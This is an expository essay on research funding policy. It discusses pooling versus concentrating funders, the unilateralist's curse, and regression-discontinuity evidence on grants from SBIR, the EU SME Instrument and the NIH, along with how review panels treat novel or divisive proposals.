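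The field could do better by pooling the five opinions. If a grant requires approval from any two of the five, 47 good ideas and only 20 bad ones pass, and funding them all costs less than the single funder spent. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) likewise finds that when places are limited, judges who all use one evaluation generally end up with applicants they value less than those they would have chosen by evaluating independently. So a field can gain from more judges even without more money. A single donor can get many judges by regranting, which means giving other people budgets to spend on their own judgment.

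However, pooling also loses good ideas. Of the 83 good ideas that at least one funder liked, 36 had only one supporter and so fail under the two-approval rule. Unusual ideas are probably over-represented among them. Pooling therefore makes sense if wasted grants are a worse problem for the field than lost ideas.

A divided budget hurts large projects most. Suppose a project needs $30 million and each of the five funders can contribute at most $10 million. At least three of them have to agree, and for a good project the chance of that is only 16%. One large funder with the same judgment would have backed it 30% of the time. Because the project needs several approvals, the five funders now work as a hierarchy rather than a polyarchy.

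### What a large funder does better

In the calculations above, every funder is equally skilled, but a large one can afford better judges. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) models organisations that send each project to whichever of their experts knows most about it. A foundation with one programme officer can't do this. The advantage of using specialists shrinks if organisations often pick the wrong expert, a real danger with new ideas, though such mistakes matter less when the budget is large. If specialists raised a large funder's acceptance of good ideas to 60% and cut its acceptance of bad ones to 3%, it would back 60 good ideas and 27 bad ones. That is as many good ideas as the five funders with a correlation of 0.6 found, with fewer than half as many grants.

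Having fewer funders also means less work writing and reviewing applications. If 1,000 proposals go to five independent funders instead of one, the number of reviews rises from 1,000 to about 4,350, even if applicants stop applying as soon as they get a grant. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many judges an organisation should have, taking the cost of evaluation into account. The answer depends on how much an extra evaluation costs and how much it improves the decision, so a field should have more judges if its proposals are cheap to evaluate and its mistakes are expensive.

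Large funders can also make long commitments. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give researchers a few large grants or many small ones. Supporters of large grants argue that stable money lets researchers take risks, recruit good colleagues and buy equipment that small grants can't cover. Most of the literature leans towards smaller grants, and most of the studies that measured results found that returns level off or fall above a certain size. At one of the US National Institutes of Health, for example, laboratories with more than about $300,000 a year produced only modestly more than those with just under that amount. But a large funder can make small grants as well as pay for equipment, such as a particle accelerator, that a small funder can't afford.

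A field with a single large funder depends heavily on who runs it. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how organisations appoint managers, and found that quality varies more over time in a centralised system, partly because one very capable person at the top does so much good. A poor one can presumably do as much damage. A field with one excellent funder may therefore be better off than one with five ordinary funders while that funder stays excellent, but applicants have nowhere else to go if it gets worse.

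### Projects that do harm

In the example, a bad idea only wastes a grant. Some projects can hurt people who had no say in the decision, and for these the same formula is an argument against having many funders. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of people. The most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

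Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits earlier but had not.

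Suppose ten of the 900 bad ideas in the funding example would do serious harm. On average, one funder would back 0.5 of them and five independent funders would back 2.3. The five would also back 53 more good ideas than one funder would. Ignoring the cost of the grants, five funders are still better than one unless each harmful project cancels out the benefit of about 30 good ideas. That is very unlikely for most research, but easy to imagine for work on dangerous viruses.

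As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, voting, or requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before acting alone. In one version of their model, a lone decider should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four deciders should wait for an estimate above 1. By the same reasoning, a funder should treat other funders' refusals as evidence. Before backing a risky project that four others have turned down, it should find out why they refused. It also matters whether the four decided independently, because four refusals based on one adviser's opinion are not much more informative than one.

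The authors acknowledge, as an objection to their proposal, that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who ignored the majority. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting a general pressure to conform. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this pressure is still strong, partly because institutions withhold money and promotion from dissenters, and that in most areas independent action does far more good than harm. For research funding, the essay seems right about the typical project, since a bad grant usually produces a paper that few people read. Its argument is weaker for the rare project whose effects nobody can reverse, because a long record of harmless failures is little evidence that such a project is safe.

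Funders can use different rules for ordinary and dangerous projects. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them. Similarly, any one funder could approve an ordinary project, but a project that might endanger outsiders would also need approval from an independent reviewer. If that reviewer were as strict as the funders in the example, the expected number of harmful grants would fall from 2.3 to about 0.1. The reviewer would also reject 70% of the good projects it reviewed, so the list of dangers that trigger a review would have to be short.

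## What happens to projects that just miss a grant

Most funders rank their applicants and fund as many as the budget allows. The last applicant to win a grant and the first to miss one are usually similar, and a slightly different budget would have changed the result for one of them. Economists who obtain the ranked lists can compare what later happens to applicants just above and just below the cutoff to see how a refusal affects them, a method called regression discontinuity.

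### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Suppose an agency runs many competitions for small firms. In each one, judges rank ten firms and the money runs out after third place. Some years later, an economist counts how many firms in each place went on to find private investors. These figures are invented:

| Place in the ranking | Won a grant | Later found investors |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Yes | 30% |
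| 2nd | Yes | 28% |
| 3rd | Yes | 26% |
| 4th | No | 14% |
| 5th | No | 12% |
| 6th | No | 10% |

The three winners found investors 28% of the time on average, and the next three firms 12%. Part of this gap of 16 percentage points arose because the judges ranked better firms higher. Among both winners and losers, the chance of finding an investor fell by about 2 points with each place down the ranking. Without a grant, the third firm would therefore have had a chance of about 16%, slightly better than the fourth firm's. Its actual chance was 26%, so the grant added 10 points. The other 6 points of the gap came from the judges' choice of firms.

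This reasoning fails if the judges know where the line will fall, because they could raise a favourite's score above it. It also fails if the firms on either side differed before the decision. Economists check for this by comparing the firms' ages, earlier patents and past investment. If any of these differs sharply across the line, something other than the grant may explain the result.

The 10-point difference applies only to firms near the cutoff. No ninth-place firm ever won, so we can't see what one would have done with the money. Proposals that the judges found absurd tend to rank that low, and ideas that were never submitted were not ranked at all.

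The method also misses effects that a competition has on everyone who enters. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a reward can be valuable because people work harder to reach the threshold, even if receiving it changes nothing. The method misses harmful effects for the same reason. If all ten firms dropped their boldest plans to please the judges, comparing the third and fourth firms would not reveal this, because both would have done it.

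### Small firms with unproven technology

The best-known study of this kind concerns the Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which American federal agencies must spend part of their research budgets on small firms. The Department of Energy runs its part as a series of narrow competitions, on subjects such as solar-powered desalination. Outside experts review the proposals, and officials rank them without knowing how many will be funded. A separate office then decides that number. About ten firms enter each competition, and on average 1.7 win.

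The economist Sabrina Howell got access to the department's secret rankings as an unpaid employee. A first-phase award paid $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that a technology could function. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2017.

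So for every 100 firms that just missed an award, about ten raised venture capital anyway and nine failed to raise it because they had no grant. The other 81 would not have raised it even with a grant. Nine in a hundred is a substantial loss for lack of $150,000 each. But venture capitalists back many bad ideas, so some of the nine may not have deserved the money, and a firm without venture capital can still bring its technology to market, though more slowly.

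An award might have this effect because it reassures investors that government experts approve of a firm, or because the firm uses the money to build something that convinces them. Howell's evidence favours the second explanation. Once she accounted for the awards, the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Nearly all of the roughly thirty venture capitalists she interviewed said they did not treat it as one. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won its first award in May 2011 and spent it on engineering and prototype tests. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the tests. In the earlier example of two laboratories that looked identical to an investor, a cheap test like this would have got the better one funded.

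If the rankings were weak because officials could not tell the better firms from the worse ones, firms well below the cutoff might have gained about as much from an award as those near it. The department was probably turning away good projects throughout its list, and a larger number of small awards would have funded some of them.

Winners of the first phase could apply for a second award of $1 million, which did much less. Howell found that its effect on venture capital was tiny or even negative. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports that it doubled firms' patents, weighted by later citations, but had no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. The first award raised the same measure of patents by about 250% and cost less than a sixth as much. Too few firms entered each second-phase competition to compare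 those just above and just below the cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. That method tends to overstate a grant's effect, which makes the poor result more convincing.

Many of the most promising firms had dropped out before the larger second-phase grants began, so the results of those grants don't show that large grants are ineffective. Almost 40% of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. A disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital, and the rules excluded firms that were mostly owned by investors or had changed their business strategy.

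The first-phase award helped young firms most, and its effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each previous award a firm had won. Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. In this programme and a similar one at the US Air Force, awards to larger firms that won repeatedly seem to have replaced money the firms would have raised privately.

### A certificate without the money

The European Union copied the American programme in 2014 and called its version the SME Instrument, after "small and medium-sized enterprises". Four experts scored each proposal separately, and those with at least 12 points out of 15 qualified for a grant. The average grant was €1.6 million. Between 2014 and 2017 the programme received 14,904 applications and made 719 grants.

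*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared firms that scored just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. A grant more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity and increased its patents, weighted by citations, by 15% to 31%. Grants also made firms grow faster and less likely to fail. Younger and smaller firms gained more, as did firms in poorer regions.

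In an average competition, about 36% of applicants got no grant because the money ran out, although the experts had judged them worth funding. That is roughly five such firms for every winner. Each of the refused firms received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help it find money elsewhere. Santoleri and colleagues found that firms with the seal did no better than other firms without a grant. This supports Howell's view that the money matters more than the approval. It also suggests that other funders did not step in for these firms, despite the experts' endorsement.

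In Europe, the SME Instrument's large grants worked, but its €50,000 grants for early tests of an idea had no measurable effect, unlike the small grants in the American programme. Santoleri and colleagues suggest that €50,000 was too little and that the work was too far from the market. European firms could also apply directly for the large grant, so the programme did not lose its best candidates between phases as the American one did. A sensible reading is that a grant has to be large enough to answer the question investors are asking, and that the amount needed varies with the technology and the place.

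Results elsewhere are mixed. Santoleri and colleagues cite one study that found no effect of a Chinese innovation subsidy on firms' survival, patents or venture funding, and another that found no average effect of a programme in northern Italy on investment. A programme in Michigan helped firms survive and raise money but did not increase their patents. These programmes covered a narrower region or range of industries than the European one, and a badly chosen or badly designed subsidy can easily go to firms that don't need it.

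### Established scientists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. Its budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965, and official reviewers soon asked whether its grants were only replacing money from charities and companies. Sampat's *Taking Stock* traces this worry to a 1955 government report. A later committee concluded that federal grants had stimulated other giving, but it relied on overall trends, which can't show what would have happened to a particular scientist.

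Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. Receiving a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years. This was an increase of 7%, so comparable applicants without the grant published about 14 papers. Their explanation is that scientists who are turned down by the NIH find funding elsewhere.

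Replacement money helps the applicant, but a funder that supports a scientist whom the NIH turned down has less for its own next candidate. The loss may fall on somebody much further down a different list, and a comparison of applicants just above and below the NIH's cutoff would not detect it.

New money can also change the work. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. According to the NBER summary, a sharp fall nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company and doubled the chance of being named on a patent. Publications declined, especially the more basic and more cited ones, but a count of papers would have missed much of the change in direction. The change came partly from a shift to company funding, since companies usually write contracts that give them rights to the results.

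### Scientists at the start of their careers

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one in the same period. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups had been indistinguishable beforehand in publications, citations and nine other respects.

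Narrowly missing a grant increased a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points, or about one additional departure for every eight scientists who narrowly missed. Some of those who left presumably continued their research in industry or with other funders, so this is an upper limit on how many gave up research because of the near miss.

Those who stayed did surprisingly well. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. They had less money from the NIH and no extra money from other funders. Wang and colleagues concluded that early failure improves the people who persist.

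The near misses were still ahead after Wang and colleagues tried to account for the possibility that the weakest of them had left. They removed some narrow winners too, choosing those with many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people.

That answer is weaker than it looks. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with applications to six funders in Europe and North America, and suggested how the removal test could fail. Suppose that of 100 near misses, only the 30 with the best-cited recent work apply again, while 36 of 100 narrow winners apply again regardless of their record. Removing the six weakest of those winners leaves 30 fairly ordinary scientists to compare with the 30 best near misses, who will look stronger even if failure taught them nothing. When the replication counted everyone near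 the line, including those who never reapplied, the two groups had about the same number of citations. A referee noted that the original advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders. This leaves little support for the idea that failure makes scientists better.

The replication did confirm that early success leads to later success, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. The effect was small near the funding line, where 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones won a later grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found a much bigger gap in a Dutch programme, where narrow winners collected more than twice as much money over the next eight years as near misses with almost the same scores. This was partly because only 40% of near misses entered later contests, compared with 60% of winners, according to Chemistry World's *Award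 success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful British applicants with similar unsuccessful ones. Awards raised applicants' later research income but had no detectable effect on how much they published or how often others cited them. The study matched applicants on their recorded characteristics instead of using a cut-off, so it is more open to hidden differences between the groups. Its results still agree with Jacob and Lefgren's.

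### Why a refusal costs a small firm more

An established professor who is turned down for a grant usually keeps a salary and a laboratory, may hold another grant, and can send a revised proposal to the same agency or a different one. A young energy company often has nothing to sell, and investors are reluctant to pay just to find out whether its technology works, so a small public grant may be its only way to get the evidence that would attract other money.

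The cases in between fit this explanation. Firms that had already won many awards gained little from another. By contrast, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) shows that when a laboratory depended on one NIH grant, interruptions of more than 30 days pushed some of its staff out of jobs in the United States, even though the agency later renewed the grant. A junior researcher on a temporary contract often can't wait for such a gap to end, though the professor in charge may recover from it.

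Part of the contrast comes from what economists measure. A small firm usually has one main technology, which is likely to be abandoned if the firm fails. A scientist has many ideas, and one who is refused a grant for a risky project can drop it, do something safer and publish just as many papers. Jacob and Lefgren's result therefore shows that established scientists stay productive after a refusal, but not that they carry out the refused projects. Nobody seems to have followed a large set of refused scientific proposals to see whether anyone ever did the work.

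### A smaller NIH

Near misses are a small part of any field, and other funders can fund some of them, but a deep budget cut would leave thousands of scientists looking for replacement money at once. In 2025 the American government proposed cutting the NIH's budget by nearly 40%. The eventual harm was much smaller than first planned, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied what such a cut would have done in the past. They used the scores that NIH reviewers give every proposal to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants made between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller agency would have refused. They then looked for links between that research and patents on new drugs, as Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*

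MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* covers 557 small-molecule drugs, a type often taken as pills, that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. Forty had patents that acknowledged direct NIH support, which for 14 of them came from a grant in the bottom 40%. About 286 of the 557 drugs (51.4%) had a patent citing at least one publication from such a grant. These include the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*.

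These citations don't show that 286 drugs would have been lost without the funding. Patents cite research for many reasons, sometimes only as background. Another laboratory might have made the same finding, or the original scientists might have found other money, as the applicants Jacob and Lefgren studied did. A company might also have reached the same drug by a different route or a few years later.

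The measure would give a high figure for almost any large group of grants. Suppose a patent cites four NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40% chance of coming from a low-ranked grant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In the real data, about 331 drugs had patents that cited NIH-funded research, and 86% of those drugs had patents that cited research from the bottom 40% of grants. A stricter measure, which requires at least a quarter of a patent's citations to be to research from low-ranked grants, reduces the count from 286 drugs to 65.

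The study may also miss some losses because it leaves out grants made after 2007, research that influenced a drug only through other research, and scientists who would have left the field without funding. We can't tell from the citations whether more or fewer than 14 drugs depended on the low-ranked grants.

The 14 drugs are 35% of the 40 drugs with direct support, close to the 40% we would expect if low-ranked grants were as likely to lead to a drug as high-ranked ones. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Howell's finding about the Department of Energy's rankings. If reviewers can't pick out the most useful research among the proposals they fund, the next proposals down the list are probably worth funding too.

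### Cancer trials that nobody ran

These studies all start with people who applied for money. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) instead looked for research that companies never started. Their work is the closest available measure of ideas that nobody tried.

A patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies usually file before they test a drug on patients, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. Suppose a company has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. If most patients with advanced cancer die within a year or two, a trial might take three years and leave 17 years of protection. For a cancer caught early, the company might have to wait 15 years for a clear difference in survival, which would leave only five. American law restores only some of the lost time. Companies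 that care more about early profits than later ones have a further reason to avoid the long trial.

Budish and colleagues found about 12,000 cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 for patients whose cancer had spread, roughly 10% of whom survive for five years. They found only about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials were about preventing cancer.

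Two findings suggest that this pattern arose because the waiting time itself put companies off, and not just because patients with advanced cancer need new drugs more urgently or because early cancers might offer scientists fewer promising leads. First, among blood cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. For these cancers, regulators often accept changes in the blood or bone marrow as evidence that a drug works, so a company need not wait to see how long patients live. Second, publicly funded trials leaned less towards short projects than company trials did.

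Budish and colleagues estimated that the missing research led to the loss of about 890,000 life-years among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. The figure is rough because it depends on how much the missing trials would have achieved, which nobody can check directly. But even a tenth of it would be a large loss among patients diagnosed in one country in one year.

More companies would not have solved this problem, because a slow trial uses up patent time for any company that runs one. Budish and colleagues consider three remedies: letting companies use earlier signs that a drug works, subsidising long trials with public money, and starting a drug's protection when it reaches the market.

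## How grant panels treat new and risky ideas

Public agencies can pay for research that companies avoid, such as slow cancer trials, but a panel of scientists usually has to rate the proposal highly first. Critics have complained for decades that panels prefer safe work to new ideas. Most of the evidence comes from the NIH, because it is large and economists have been able to study its scores.

### From application to pay line

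Whether a call for proposals names a subject or leaves the choice to the scientist, the NIH sends each proposal to a review group of about twenty scientists who know the field. According to the NIH (2026), at least three of them write critiques and score the proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The group normally discusses only the half of its proposals that these reviewers scored best. Every member then scores each discussed proposal on the same scale. The NIH averages these scores and multiplies the result by ten, so final scores range from 10 to 90.

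The NIH turns many of these scores into percentiles, which rank a proposal against others that the same group reviewed. This keeps a group that scores generously from getting more than its share of the money. Until 2026, according to the NIH (2025), about half of its institutes also set a pay line, the worst percentile they would normally fund. With a pay line of 12, an institute funded most proposals in the top 12% and refused most others, though directors could make exceptions. Between 2003 and 2007, 13% of standard research grants went to proposals that had missed the pay line, according to a government report that Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) cite in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*.

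### When reviewers disagree

Suppose an institute can afford every proposal that scores 32 or better, and a group of twenty votes on these two:

| Proposal | Ten reviewers give | The other ten give | Average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Divisive | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 35 |

The institute funds the steady proposal over the divisive one, even though half the panel thought the divisive one was exceptional and nobody thought the steady one was.

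An average treats every point on the scale as equally valuable, but the best research can be worth many times as much as good research. Suppose a project that deserves a 1 produces $100 million in benefits, one that deserves a 3 produces $20 million, and one that deserves a 6 produces nothing. If the two halves of the group are equally likely to be right, the divisive proposal is worth $50 million on average and the steady one $20 million. But the ten sceptics may have found a fatal flaw that the others missed, in which case the institute was right to refuse.

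A discussion might settle who is right, but the divisive proposal may never get one. Suppose the group discusses only proposals whose scores from three first readers average 3.5 or lower, where lower is better. The divisive proposal qualifies with an average of 2.7 if its readers are two enthusiasts and a sceptic, but misses the cutoff with 4.3 if they are one enthusiast and two sceptics. It therefore has a 50% chance of being discussed, depending on who reads it first, while the steady proposal is always discussed.

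In 2026, NIH review groups have discussed only 30–35% of proposals to clear a backlog left by a government shutdown, according to *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, a UCSF notice to university researchers. Proposals in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, but a reviewer who favours one has no chance to persuade sceptical colleagues.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank real, anonymized proposals, each with thirty invented reviewer scores. The researchers favored proposals that divided reviewers. On average, they would accept a score a tenth of a point worse for each extra unit of variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average. In the table, every score for the divisive proposal is 2.5 points from the average, so the variance is 2.5², or 6.25.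 The researchers would therefore have treated its average of 3.5 as roughly a 2.9, just enough to beat the steady proposal.

Experts who worked closest to a proposal's subject were the most tolerant of disagreement about it. When Carson and colleagues applied these experts' preferences to scores from several review exercises, about 10% of funding decisions changed when money was tight. In a second experiment, researchers whose budget shrank tended to drop the divisive projects, while those whose budget grew added few of them.

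The experiment measured what scientists would choose, and their preference for proposals that divide reviewers could be mistaken. Testing it would require checking whether those proposals lead to better research, but the NIH has not let outside researchers see individual reviewers' scores.

### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

Averaging reviewers' scores can only hurt a new idea if some reviewers dislike it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers do dislike new ideas by redesigning a grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. The organisers hid the applicants' names and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who scored the likely impact from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. The top twelve proposals won $2,500 each and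 had a better chance at a later round worth $1 million.

A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in a published paper. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the subject, the author's record and the length of the proposal. This is a very large penalty, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6 and only 12 of 150 proposals could win.

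Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. So a scientist who wants a grant has good reason to propose something slightly original, which may explain why applicants and critics describe the same panels so differently.

Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own work, with the closest reviewers scoring roughly a point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. The pattern did not fit the explanation that reviewers were protecting their own careers.

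The result about specialists is firm because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but the study could not randomize how novel each proposal was. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average, and many untried combinations of medical topics presumably produce nothing useful. Even if the low scores were accurate, they could lead a funder to the wrong decision if novel proposals also had a better chance of a very large success.

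There is some evidence that novel work has a better chance of becoming highly influential. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), studied research articles published in 2001 and counted an article as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more. These articles had already been finished and published, so they probably had better prospects than the average novel proposal.

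The delay causes trouble for scientists on ordinary grants, because someone who publishes a highly original paper in the second year of a four-year grant has to apply for more money before most of the citations arrive. Few people noticed Karikó's 2005 paper on modified RNA at first, so a panel in 2007 would not have seen it as much of an achievement.

Scientists drop between a third and a half of their rejected grant proposals, along with the line of research behind them, according to a 1990 estimate by Daryl Chubin and Edward Hackett that Boudreau and colleagues cite. The estimate is old and doesn't measure how many of the dropped ideas were good.

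### How well the scores predict results

The main reply to the critics is a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which compared the scores of about 137,000 NIH grants with the research that followed. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse were followed by 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, even among applicants with similar publications, past grants and universities. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. The same difference in score went with about 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the scores predicted rare successes at least as well as ordinary ones.

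Li and Agha's finding is strong evidence that panels can recognise important work. However, they could follow only proposals that the NIH had funded. If a panel split over a brilliant idea and the NIH refused it, their data would not include it. Panels could therefore rank conventional proposals very well and still reject most unusual ones.

Many of the older grants also had percentiles too poor to be funded today, so Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data using only the 102,740 grants in the top 20%, where most pay lines now fall. Percentiles explained about 1% of the differences in the grants' productivity. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, choosing them by percentile, it would have kept 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% by coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

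The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Citations vary so much from grant to grant that percentile scores can predict a useful difference in the average and still explain very little of the variation. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, grants ten percentile points apart differed by nearly 100 citations on average, which is a lot when half of the grants had fewer than 128. Part of that difference may come from changes over time, because citations became more common as pay lines became stricter, and Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the grant.

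An agency that makes thousands of grants should still use reviewers' scores, since they do better than chance on average. But for an applicant ranked at the 13th percentile when the agency funds only up to the 12th, the refusal is close to arbitrary. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick the best 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among them by lottery.

### Early winners and patient funders

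NIH reviewers also judge the applicant, so an early grant can help a scientist win later ones. In the Dutch programme that Bol and colleagues studied, applicants who narrowly won an early grant went on to win more later grants than those who narrowly missed, partly because more of them applied again (60% compared with 40%). If both groups had the same success rate, that difference alone would give the early winners 50% more later grants per person. The rest of the gap may come from panels that prefer people who already have a grant, or from the work that the first grant paid for.

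Each grant panel chooses among scientists who got past earlier panels. If the first panel favours safe work, later ones will see fewer scientists who pursue new or risky ideas. In 2026 the NIH asked for comments on a plan to limit how many research grants one scientist can hold at once. A limit would spread the money more widely, but it would not change the kind of work panels favour.

The terms of a grant can also make scientists cautious. A standard NIH grant usually pays for a planned set of experiments over three to five years, and a scientist whose experiments fail may struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, chooses people rather than projects. It supports them for seven years at a time (five until the late 2010s), lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. When it drops scientists, it gives them some time to find other money.

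Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), compared 73 HHMI scientists with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants. They estimated that HHMI support led scientists to publish 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more failures, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

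HHMI's scientists had more failures, which we would not expect if HHMI had merely found more reliable people. They may have taken more risks, or they may have run bigger laboratories that published more of everything. Bigger laboratories alone would not explain why the number of most-cited papers grew so much faster than the rest.

HHMI tries to find people who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may have noticed promise that does not show up in prizes or publications. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists with similar records, which reduces this selection problem but does not remove it. HHMI is also generous, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of money rather than the longer, more forgiving terms. The study's results are a good reason for other funders to try such terms, but we shouldn't expect the same gains if a funder offers them to everyone.

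### Who chooses the question

An agency that specifies what it wants can exclude an idea before any reviewer reads it. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied this in the US Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The Air Force had always held contests on narrow subjects, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open contests, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. In both kinds of contest, three officials scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many firms won.

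Among 2,283 firms that had never won such an award, Howell and colleagues compared those just above and just below the cutoff. Winning an open contest raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by about 12 percentage points, a patent by about 9, and a military contract outside the programme by about 11. Winning a conventional contest improved none of these. Its only apparent benefit was a better chance of winning another award from the same programme, and the evidence for that was weak. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine.

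The true effects could be a good deal smaller or larger than these estimates. Almost 10% of applicants to the open contests already had venture capital, compared with about 2% in the conventional contests, so open contests may work only because they bring in start-ups that investors like.

Howell and colleagues tested whether the kind of firm that applied explained their results. The results barely changed when they adjusted for each firm's age, size and type of technology. Within the conventional programme, awards increased patenting more when the topic was broader. Among 507 firms that first applied to a conventional contest and later to an open one, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points, but its effect on venture capital was no longer clear after the adjustments. So the kind of firm probably explains some of the effect on investment,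 and much less of the effect on military contracts.

The result for conventional Air Force topics seems to conflict with that for the Department of Energy's grants, which helped small firms even though officials had chosen the topics. Howell and colleagues point out that the energy topics were broader than the Air Force's, and that the Air Force programme had more firms that won repeatedly. A moderately specific call for proposals may do little harm. Asking for a particular replacement for silver paint is probably worse, because officials must already know what they need and the winner may have no other buyers.

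Open calls can also leave a problem neglected. If nobody proposes work on a disease, an agency has to ask for it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used NIH calls on particular subjects to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He found that even a small change required a large amount. But the calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

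Myers measured how hard it is to attract scientists to a subject. It may be much easier to drive them away from one, because a scientist with no other funder cannot continue, even if they want to. His result therefore doesn't show that researchers won't change their work much to please funders.

### The NIH since 2025

Recent changes at the NIH affect both how many grants it makes and who decides on them. Congress rejected the government's proposed cut and kept the agency's 2026 budget about level, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). The number of grants still fell, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). New awards and competitive renewals fell by 19% in 2025, then recovered to 2% below the 2024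 level.

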